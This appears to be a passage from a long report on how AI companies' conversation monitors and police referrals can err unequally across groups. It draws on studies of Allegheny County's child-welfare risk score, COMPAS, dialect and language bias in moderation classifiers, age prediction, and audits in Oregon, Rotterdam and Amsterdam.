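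Canadian law also allows companies to report in some circumstances. The federal private-sector privacy act, PIPEDA, allows an organisation to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. An organisation that does so must tell the person concerned in writing without delay. A separate provision for reporting suspected offences to the authorities has no such requirement, so users can't count on receiving notice. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a privileged report about a dangerous man. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of serious injury or death to an identifiable person or group. Its decision did not create a general duty to warn.

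British Columbia claims that OpenAI was negligent in failing to alert the police. If the province wins, AI companies could be liable for damages when they stay silent, even without a new statute. The province's attorney general also wants legislation. Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, quotes her as saying the case shows an urgent need for "strong national safeguards", but this call for regulation does not include a specific duty or a threshold for when it would apply.

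A digital-law specialist the BBC interviewed about the Brazilian case suggested that a duty might arise when there is a definite victim, the user has the means to act, and the risk is immediate. This standard would be narrower than OpenAI's present practice, since the company no longer expects a user to spell out the target, means and timing. It would give users more certainty about what a company may report, but it would miss some real attackers, who have no reason to describe their plans so fully.

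Privacy objections apply even to voluntary reporting. The criminal lawyer who objected to the partial record in Brazil warned that the police could end up investigating anyone whose words an AI had interpreted as a threat. Companies also reserve more discretion than many users probably realise. Constantin reported that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to make disclosures it believes are reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, so a threat to burn down an empty building could qualify.

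A U.S. law that required companies to scan conversations to catch more attackers might also make the evidence against those attackers harder to use. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but it generally doesn't apply when a private company searches its own service. If a statute required the searches, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents and needed warrants.

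A duty to report conversations that reviewers have already read would largely avoid that problem, but the penalties would still affect what companies report. Pennsylvania's hotline received a surge of reports after the state expanded the list of people who must report suspected child abuse. If a law punished AI companies for failing to report but never for reporting carelessly, they would have a strong incentive to send the police doubtful cases too.

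## Unequal errors across groups

A single false positive rate or recall figure for all users can hide large differences between groups. A monitor might flag harmless messages twice as often in one dialect as in another, or miss most of the threats in a language it handles badly. Researchers have argued for years about whether the AFST treats Black and white families fairly, partly because people define "fair" in several ways and a score usually can't meet all the definitions at once.

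### Why different base rates produce different errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defined the main criteria for scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In child-welfare terms, they are:

- Calibration: a given score means the same chance of harm in every group. If 30% of the white children who score 15 are in danger, so are 30% of the Black children who score 15.
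- Predictive parity: above a chosen threshold, precision is the same in every group.
- Equal error rates: the false positive rate is the same in every group, and so is the false negative rate, which is the share of real cases that the score misses (1 minus recall).
- Disparate impact: a policy unintentionally does disproportionate harm to one group. This depends on what people do with the score, so even a calibrated score can lead to it.

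A calibrated score doesn't always have predictive parity. If most of the flagged children in one group score 20 and most in another score 18, precision will be higher in the first group even though a given score corresponds to the same risk in both.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they were arguing about, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that with unequal base rates, predictive parity makes equal error rates impossible:

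FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision, and FNR is the false negative rate. The equation is the earlier formula for precision, rearranged. It holds for any score and any threshold because it follows from counting.

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 families in each of two groups. In both groups, half of the flags are right (PPV = 0.5) and the score misses one real case in five (FNR = 0.2). The base rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

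| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in danger | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Other families | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 20% |

A family in group B with no child in danger is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar family in group A. To get a false positive rate of 9% in both groups without missing more children, the agency would have to reduce the false flags in group B from 160 to 71. That would take a better model for group B and would raise precision there to 69%, so flags would no longer be equally reliable in both groups. The agency could instead raise the threshold for group B, but it would miss more endangered children in that group. Precision and both error rates can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or no harmless case is ever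 flagged.

The difference matters more when the penalty is harsher. If an AI company suspended every flagged account for 30 days and the error rates were those in the table, harmless users in group A would lose an average of 2.7 days of access and those in group B would lose 6. If the company only showed flagged users a helpline banner, few people would object to the difference.

The equation also takes the base rate as given, which for the AFST is the rate at which courts remove children from home. Only 13.5% of Allegheny County's population is Black, but about half of its hotline reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite evidence that part of the difference in maltreatment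 is real, because poverty raises the risk and Black families are more often poor. If courts and agencies remove Black children more readily, a score can satisfy predictive parity for removal and still overstate the danger to Black children.

### The score alone and screeners with the score

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those based on the score alone. In the hypothetical score-only case, the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 to 20 and no one else. The county has never used the AFST this way, but critics fear that an agency short of money might.

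The original paper reported a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children for the score alone, and 9 for staff using it. The gaps were slightly smaller when Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis on the county's corrected data. The last row of the table follows from the counts they published, though they didn't make that comparison themselves.

| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in points |
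|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 or higher | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, mandatory threshold (18 or higher) | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap for the score alone depends heavily on the threshold. The 17.9-point gap comes from the rule that starts at 15, which would have investigated 58% of all the children, considerably more than staff did. With the stricter threshold, the gap is 11.7 points, which is still larger than the gap for staff. The study of the software fault held the number of investigations constant and also found a wider gap for the tool alone. It is therefore fairly certain that the gap is wider with the score alone than with staff.

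Accuracy also differed more between Black and white children with the score alone than with staff using it. The gap was 13.6 points for the score and 5.8 for staff, measured against the outcomes the AFST was built to predict.

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed staff to find out why the racial gap was narrower. Staff considered everything they knew about a report, including the allegation, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. They were also trying to judge something other than the chance of removal within two years. Together, these practices narrowed the gap, though none required staff to think about race.

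Human discretion doesn't always have this effect. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with Albright's study of bail, in which judges departed from a risk score's recommendations more often for some kinds of defendant than for others. The judges' decisions were more racially unequal than both the recommendations and the decisions judges made before they had the score. A company therefore can't assume that adding reviewers will make a biased monitor fairer.

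### How household scores and old records affect families

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation that campaigns on these issues, audited a version of the AFST using data and model weights from the county. Its paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, focuses on design decisions that developers may see as technical but that change which families get investigated.

One decision was to give a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. The audit describes an imaginary family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The hotline report is about the 5-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol. There is a good argument for this design, because county staff must assess every child in a report and one child in danger is reason enough to visit. But it raises household scores overall. If each child had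 an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a household with three children would have a 39% chance of getting such a score. Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real increase is smaller.

When the auditors scored each child separately, Black and non-Black families were about equally likely to receive most scores, with exceptions at 1 and 20. The household rule and the county's cut-offs for age and score would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size doesn't explain the difference, because Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

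The choice of records matters too. Black children named as alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white children to have been on juvenile probation. The AFST also counted probation records for other members of the household, no matter how old the records were. Some of its "ever in" variables never expire, so a family can't improve its score by staying out of trouble.

| Households with a record of | Black | Non-Black |
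|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Time in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Disability can affect the score through records of public mental-health and addiction services. The auditors found people whose data were identical except for a record that the alleged perpetrator had used such services, and those with the record scored up to 3 points higher. A parent who pays a private therapist probably leaves no such record, so the tool may give two people with the same condition different scores because one is poorer.

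These records added very little to the model's accuracy. The original model gave a child who was later removed a higher score than one who wasn't 73.9% of the time. When the auditors retrained it without the juvenile probation data, that figure fell only to 73.7%. Removing the behavioural-health records, the "ever in" variables or all three sets together also lowered it by less than one percentage point. Without the probation data, the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. This is the audit's most useful finding for other developers, because if two models are almost equally accurate, accuracy can't justify choosing the one that burdens a particular group more.

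The 33% and 20% figures are weaker evidence of unfairness because they compare how often each group gets the label, not how many of the labelled children were in danger. As the equation shows, a score can produce unequal shares because base rates differ, because the records or labels are biased, or both. The ACLU declined to judge whether the tool met any statistical definition of fairness, partly because removal is itself an agency's decision. The county did not comment on the findings before publication.

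### The gap before and after the AFST

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the gap between Black and white families changed when the county adopted the tool. They studied 79,725 hotline reports, made from January 2010 to September 2019, that staff could choose to investigate or close. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named at least one white child and no Black children.

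Before the AFST, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child. After its adoption, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with similar allegations, family details and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points before adoption and narrowed by 3.1 points, or 48%, afterward.

Most of the change came from reports that scored 18 to 20, where the software usually set a default to investigate. Staff had previously been more likely to investigate these high-scoring reports when they were about Black children than when they were about white children with equally high scores. The default reduced that gap by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The improvement lasted among these reports, but the overall gap partly returned in later years.

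The tool may also have reduced the gap in removals. Reports about Black children had been roughly 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. That gap shrank by 1.7 points in the researchers' preferred analysis, where the control group was allegations the county must investigate by law. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but a simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar and statistically stronger result.

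The researchers also used what happened after each decision to count likely mistakes. They calculated error rates as shares of all reports, whereas the definitions above use shares of harmless reports or of real cases.

| Share of all reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
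| Investigated, with no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, with no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every rate fell for both groups, but the differences between the groups hardly changed in the first two rows. In the first row, reports about Black children were 1.5 percentage points more likely to be closed before a removal, both before and after adoption. In the second row, the difference went from 5.8 points to 5.6. An investigation that doesn't lead to a removal may still have helped the family, so the second row surely overstates the number of needless visits.

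Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the three authors, disclose in the paper that they built the AFST under contract with the county and still work with it. The study's design also has a weakness, because the main screening result has no separate control group. If something else changed how staff treated Black and white families in 2016, the result could reflect that change rather than the tool. This is less likely because the effect was concentrated among high scores, and another policy would have had to affect the same range.

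### How the three findings fit together

Three findings about the tool can all be true because each study uses a different baseline. Cheng and colleagues found that the score alone would produce a wider racial gap than staff produce when they use it. The ACLU compared the tool's labels with equal treatment of Black and other households, and found that it labels Black households high-risk more often. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in staff decisions narrowed after the county adopted the tool.

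An invented example shows how an unequal score can make decisions more equal. Suppose a county receives 100 reports about Black children, 40 of them with high scores, and 100 about white children, 20 of them with high scores. When staff decide without using the scores, they investigate 70% of the high-scoring Black reports, 50% of the high-scoring white reports and 40% of the remaining reports in each group. They open 52 investigations of Black families and 42 of white families, a gap of 10.

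The county then introduces a default, and staff investigate 80% of high-scoring reports in both groups. The totals rise to 56 and 48, and the gap falls to 8. If the county had investigated only high-scoring reports, the totals would have been 40 and 20, with a gap of 20. Using the score alone would produce a wider gap than staff did, but the default still narrows the gap because staff had been overlooking high-risk white children.

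In this example the gap narrows even though the county investigates more Black families. Something similar may have happened in Allegheny, where the researchers think the tool brought a disproportionate number of high-risk white families into the investigated group. That counts as progress if investigations mostly protect children, since white children had been missing out on that protection. But if investigations mostly frighten struggling parents, the county made the burden more equal only by placing it on more people.

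The studies disagree about how much the gap changed. In the re-run data, the gap among staff was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after it, a fall of 0.7 points rather than 3.3. Stapleton and colleagues counted children, and their earlier period began in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports from 2010 onwards. These choices probably explain some of the difference in results. The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills can't resolve the disagreement because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, Black children made up only 4% of the children involved with the agency there.

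### Dialect and language

A conversation monitor can treat groups unequally for the same reasons as the AFST, and also because it interprets some people's writing less accurately than others'. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers called fewer tweets offensive when they were told the writer's likely dialect.

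More recent tests show errors in both directions. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 4,616 requests for AI-generated images in five English dialects. The meaning stayed the same, so any difference in how a filter responded had to come from the wording.

An open-source filter flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It flagged no more in Indian English than in standard American English, and fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool developers use to check content, missed more harmful requests in some dialects. It caught 30.0% of them in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

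The researchers also added random typing errors to the standard requests, enough to make them as unusual, by a computer's measure, as the dialect versions. The filters did not respond to the errors as they did to dialect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the results. Retraining the open-source filter on equal amounts of each dialect largely removed the difference. The study is a limited guide to conversation monitoring because image requests are short and a language model's version of a dialect may not match how its speakers write. The Moderation API may also differ from the classifiers that scan ChatGPT.

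The differences between languages are often larger. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that the same OpenAI tool caught 59.7% of unsafe prompts in English but 29.4% in Southeast Asian languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared models on toxic prompts using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. WildGuard, an older model, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, while the newer Qwen3Guard-4B scored 92.1 and 88.4.

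A harder test casts doubt on the impression that newer models have nearly solved the problem. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages on sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked. The harmful sentences expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones resembled hate speech on the surface, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The table gives results for two of the stronger systems.

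| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems flagged little in Hindi because they handled the language poorly, and they missed far more of the hatred. A company that looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that the systems treated Hindi speakers best. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual safety models, guards against this mistake by highlighting a low false positive rate only if the model also catches at least half of the unsafe content.

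Larger models did not close the gap. Averaged over nine of the languages, the chance that the model ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for each of the two larger versions. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, it stayed between 54% and 59%, where 50% is guessing. These figures do not show how often the models would err in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose difficult sentences and the models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells online safety tools.

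Some monitors may make the opposite mistake in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a model gives text a higher risk score just because it isn't in the Latin alphabet. So a company can't correct for language by raising or lowering the threshold everywhere. If a monitor can't distinguish threats from jokes in Arabic, a lower threshold will catch more threats but also flag more jokes.

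Reviewers can correct only some of these errors. A reviewer who knows a dialect can dismiss a flag on a harmless expression, but won't see threats that the monitor failed to flag. Even excellent reviewers might therefore reduce unfair suspicion of a language community without protecting it any better.

### Mental health, fiction and age

There is less evidence on how monitors treat people who write about mental illness. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter for mental-health crises. The filter's second stage sorted 898 test items into types of crisis, with 82 false positives and 43 false negatives. These totals don't show whether the filter was less accurate on slang, metaphor or the flat, factual language some people use to describe suicidal thoughts. A company would have to count errors separately for each to find out.

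Many harmless conversations about illness, abuse and violence contain the same words as dangerous ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports in its error analysis that the safety classifier it describes sometimes confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harmful behaviour. Someone recovering from self-harm or writing a crime novel often has to mention such subjects. This may partly explain why Gaggle's alerts were so common at the arts school in Vancouver, Washington.

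Test labels can contain the same confusion. *HaloGuard 1.0* cites a benchmark that labels "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, although it is obviously a joke or a story idea. A monitor that sensibly ignored the request would appear to have missed a threat. A company that used such a benchmark to choose its monitor would favour one that wrongly flags writers.

Age is different because the company predicts the user's age and then changes the service accordingly. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). ChatGPT applies extra protections to accounts it estimates belong to someone under 18, and the estimate can change over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult whose account moves into the teenage version gets an email and can remove the restrictions by verifying their age.

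TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the feature had put some adults in the teenage version of ChatGPT. To get out, they may have to send an outside company an official identity document or a video selfie. Complaints like these show that the error happens but not how often. The opposite error is harder to notice, because a teenager misclassified as an adult has little reason to complain about missing protections.

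Research on related systems suggests that both errors could be common. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to three language models that accept audio. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that gave an answer judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18, and sometimes judged the speaker in the same recording to be under 13 on one attempt and over 18 on another. OpenAI's system uses other signals from the account, so these rates don't apply to it directly.

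Human reviewers may not help much in judging a user's age. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 untrained adults read 40 conversations, chosen to include many hard cases, and judged whether the user was a minor. They were right 72.6% of the time overall but only 54.8% of the time in borderline cases, little better than chance. A reviewer who is unsure of a user's age will probably accept the system's estimate.

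Getting a user's age right doesn't guarantee equal protection either. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) described tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which alerts to parents varied across four countries. Language, local settings or chance could explain the variation. Alerts can also fail without any such difference, as they did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

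### Testing without demographic data

The Allegheny studies were possible because the county records race. AI companies usually don't know a user's race, first language or medical history, and asking everyone would create a sensitive database that most users would rightly dislike. Guessing race from names or writing style would also be intrusive and often wrong. A company that used dialect to guess race would misclassify Black users who write in standard English and leave them out of its results for Black users.

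Even with perfect demographic data, the company would rarely learn which users were dangerous, so it would struggle to explain why it flagged one group twice as often as another. The monitor might be misreading harmless messages, or the group might contain more real threats. When events are very rare, the equation makes false positive rates almost proportional to base rates. If 10 in a million users of one language and 20 in a million users of another were planning violence, a monitor with equal precision and recall for both would flag harmless users of the second language twice as often. No company could confirm base rates that small, so none could tell how much of the gap was avoidable.

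Error rates are even harder to measure for small groups. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians checked a random sample of 600 conversations for missed risk. If reviewers find no misses in a sample of that size, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. But a group that accounts for 5% of conversations would contribute only about 30 of the 600, and finding no misses among those 30 would rule out only rates above 10% at the same confidence level.

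Companies can instead test the monitor on texts they write themselves. They know what each text means because they control it, and they don't need to know anything about real users. Two kinds of pair are particularly useful:

- Different wording, same meaning. Native speakers write a harmless joke about killing a brother in several dialects and languages, then do the same with a serious threat. Differences in the monitor's response show which ways of writing it misjudges.
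- Same wording, different meaning. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send this to groom a child, and an older sibling might send it to protect a birthday surprise. Only the rest of the conversation shows which it is.

Companies should test how a monitor responds to users' dialect separately from how it responds to what they say about themselves. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research in which language models' output about African Americans was fairly positive when race was mentioned, but negative when only the dialect suggested it. A monitor might therefore show no bias when "I am Black" is added to a standard message, but still show bias when a message is written in a dialect associated with Black speakers.

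Each test set needs to be large enough to distinguish bias from chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the gap between the best and worst languages averaged 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. With 400 cases, it averaged 4.6 points. They calculate that a company needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others', and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. These sample sizes apply separately to threats, to harmless messages, and to each type of danger.

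The cases also have to be difficult. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless conversations, a random sample of a few hundred would contain few if any false positives. A set of dark jokes, crime fiction and accounts of past abuse would produce enough to compare. These rates would be much higher than in normal use, so the company should use them to compare groups, not to estimate how many users it wrongly flags.

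A company could use the same pairs to test reviewers, randomly assigning one reviewer the standard English version of a conversation and another the dialect version. If reviewers upheld flags on the dialect version more often, they would be adding to the monitor's bias, as the judges did with the bail score. If they dismissed flags on both versions equally often, they would be correcting at least some of that bias, as staff in Allegheny did.

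## Audits and public reporting

Researchers know as much as they do about the AFST's errors because Allegheny County let them study the tool. The county commissioned an ethical review before the launch and two evaluations afterwards, and it shared data with academics and the ACLU. Each check could reveal some kinds of problem but was likely to miss others. AI companies have mostly published totals, which reveal much less, though European law will soon require more from OpenAI.

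### The ethical review before launch

Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the plan for the AFST, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published their analysis with its own reply. Dare and Gambrill worked from two papers by the developers. They could judge the reasoning behind the tool, but they couldn't find mistakes in software that wasn't yet running.

The ethicists' main argument was that the county should compare the AFST with existing practice, not perfection, because screeners were already making these decisions with their own errors and biases. They concluded that the county could ethically use the tool, and that failing to use the most accurate method would raise its own ethical problems. This argument depends on the tool being more accurate than staff, which the ethicists took as established. Stapleton and colleagues later compared the two on corrected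 data and could not tell which was more accurate.

Dare and Gambrill also accepted that racial disparities in the data could inflate some families' scores. They thought this mattered less than in predictive policing, because a high AFST score leads to a visit intended to find out whether a family needs help, while a biased policing prediction leads to another search or arrest. But the mothers Fong interviewed in Providence feared such visits enough to hide problems from people who might have helped them. Dare and Gambrill's distinction is weaker if families experience an investigation as a punishment.

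In response to the review, the county limited the score to trained staff who needed it, gave them three hours of training with realistic cases, and hired outside evaluators. It also planned to revisit the model within a year, but did not replace the first version until November 2018, 27 months after the launch.

### What the staff surveys picked up

A process evaluation examines how an organisation introduces something, not whether it works. For one such evaluation, the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed managers, staff and outside groups, and surveyed the call screeners twice, in September 2016 and February 2017. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions*, updated in April 2019, summarises the results.

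In the second survey, 94% of screeners (probably 17 of 18, judging by the published percentages) said they understood what the score predicted and how to use it. Kawakami and colleagues, who watched staff at work years later, found that most knew very little about how the tool produced its scores. Both findings can be true, because people can know what a score is meant to predict without knowing how the tool arrived at it.

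In the survey, almost three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. The software fault that corrupted many scores lasted until February 2019, two years after the survey. Staff had probably noticed some of its effects, but the county couldn't tell from their answers which scores were wrong and which they merely disagreed with. Checking the inputs behind a few dozen of the suspicious scores might have exposed the fault much earlier.

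### The Stanford evaluation

In a 2019 evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University examined whether the tool improved decisions. They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. The county had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so the evaluators used an interrupted time series, which tests for a break in an existing trend when a policy changes. They also used regressions to adjust for differences between the families reported in each period.

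They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action or if someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. Their main findings were modest:

- Decisions to investigate became more accurate, but part of the gain faded.
- Decisions to close reports became slightly less accurate, if they changed at all. The decline was concentrated among children aged 4 to 6, whose homes staff no longer had to visit before closing a report.
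- The share of children investigated had been falling before the launch, and the fall largely stopped.
- Screeners did not become significantly more consistent with one another.

The last result was disappointing because the county had adopted the tool partly to make screening more consistent. The evaluators could compare only 11 screeners, each with at least 350 reports in both periods, so they would probably have detected only a large change. In its summary of the evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services suggested two other explanations. Screeners had begun making their own recommendations to supervisors when the county introduced the tool, which gave them more room to differ, and staff often disagreed with the score.

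The county also published what happened to reports in each score category during the first version's two years of full use.

| Score category | Screened in | Accepted for services, of those screened in |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |
| All reports | 41.4% | 39.1% |
| All reports in a year before the AFST | 45.5% | 34.3% |

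The last two rows imply that out of every 1,000 reports, the county used to investigate 455 and accept 156 for services. With the tool, it investigated 414 and accepted 162. It reached about the same number of families who needed services with 41 fewer investigations, which is a worthwhile improvement if needless investigations do harm.

The tool may not account for all of the improvement, because the county changed its rules on home visits and gave screeners a larger role at the same time. The evaluation also covered a period when the software was showing many wrong scores, so it measured how the office performed with a faulty tool. The county had already replaced that version by the time the evaluators reported in March 2019.

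The county described the findings on race more favourably than the evaluators did. Its summary credited the AFST with reducing the gap between Black and white children in how often the agency opened a case. The evaluators reported no large or consistent differences between racial groups. The gap had narrowed partly because the agency opened more cases for white children. Accuracy for Black children improved at first, but the gain faded until it was no longer significant.

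### Who found the faults

The county found several operational problems itself and describes them with unusual candor in its *Frequently-Asked Questions*. Academics and the ACLU mostly found problems with the tool's design and how staff used it.

| Problem | Who identified it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The software gave no score unless a child was already in the county's records | The county | It changed the rule after about four months |
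| New diagnostic codes altered the mental-health inputs | County analysts | It removed most of these inputs in the second version, in November 2018 |
| Overloaded staff sorted reports before seeing a score | The county, in late 2017 | It added support and began tracking delays |
| The test of the model's accuracy was too easy | Chouldechova and colleagues, who include developers of the tool | The county lowered its published accuracy figure |
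| Staff felt pressure not to override the tool | Kawakami and colleagues, in 2022 | They published the finding about six years after launch |

The wrong scores are hard to assign to either group, because the county disclosed the fault, which had lasted about two and a half years, and De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out how it had affected decisions.

Before launch, the researchers scored historical cases in their own software and in the county's, and checked that the results matched. The test was sensible, but it used complete records, whereas a screener runs the tool while the county is still entering information about the family. Some of the software relied on tables that the county had not yet filled in at that point. An AI company could make a similar mistake by testing its monitor on finished conversations and then using it to scan conversations in progress.

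In late 2017, understaffed call screeners had too many reports, so they sorted them into three piles by how serious they seemed. They ran the AFST on some of the "not serious" reports only a week or two later, and it then rated them high-risk. Frontline managers had not told the county's leaders about this, and the leaders wrote that they were "lucky to catch the issue at all". An audit of the algorithm would have missed the problem because the model did not cause it. An AI company could catch a similar problem by measuring how long flagged conversations wait for a reviewer.

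Allegheny's record is therefore mixed. The county noticed some faults within months, but the most damaging one went undetected through monthly quality reports, a staff survey and most of an outside evaluation. Still, the county kept enough data for outsiders to reconstruct what had gone wrong, and it published mistakes it could easily have hidden.

### How independent the checks were

The county calls its ethicists and evaluators independent, and there are good reasons to agree. None of them built the tool. Stanford won its contract in a competition with seven bids, and two peer reviewers commented on drafts. The county published the full technical report, including the weak result on consistency. It spent about a third of the project's budget on the two evaluations ($405,424 of $1,185,424). The developers have continued to study the tool themselves, and they disclose their role.

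The county paid the evaluators, chose most of the questions and wrote the summary that most people will read. The Stanford team studied accuracy, workload, disparities and consistency, but not whether the county should use jail and probation records to score families. The ACLU's auditors did examine such choices.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would need evidence that oversight works before adopting a tool. When Allegheny launched its tool, it had an ethical review but no evidence of how its own staff would act when given a score. A short pilot could have provided some.

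### Oregon, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

In 2018 Oregon introduced a tool inspired by Allegheny's, and it withdrew the tool in June 2022. The Associated Press, which had published an investigation of the AFST a few weeks earlier, reported that the state's Department of Human Services wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. The department moved to Structured Decision Making, in which staff answer set questions about a report. It told its staff that the change followed "extensive analysis", but its spokesperson gave the Associated Press few details. The withdrawal may have been right, but other agencies can't learn much from it without seeing that analysis. The withdrawal also doesn't show that the replacement was fairer.

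Rotterdam went further in letting outsiders examine its system. Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for possible fraud. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective judgements. In 2021, Rotterdam's own audit office warned about possible bias, and the city suspended the system.

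Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED then obtained the model and its code. This let them change one fact about an imaginary person, such as their sex or how well they spoke Dutch, and see how the score changed. In 2023 they reported that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. This method shows what raises a score, which a table of totals can't show. It doesn't show how often people with high scores had broken the rules, because that requires reliable records of outcomes.

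Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025. The model used only 15 characteristics and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias. The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, so the team reweighted the training data until the gap largely disappeared.

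Amsterdam then ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but in a different direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did but was no better at finding problems. The city dropped the project after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on outside consultants.

Amsterdam's pilot is the best of these examples for an AI company to copy. The model passed its bias test on old data but failed on new applications, and the city found this out before using the system on everyone. A company could similarly run a new monitor alongside the old one and have reviewers check the new monitor's flags before they affect any user.

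### What AI companies publish

OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals on 30 October 2026, in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, that is about one referral in three months for every five million users. This rate shows roughly how rare referrals are, but not how often they are right. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the monitor flagged, how many the reviewers dismissed, and what the police found.

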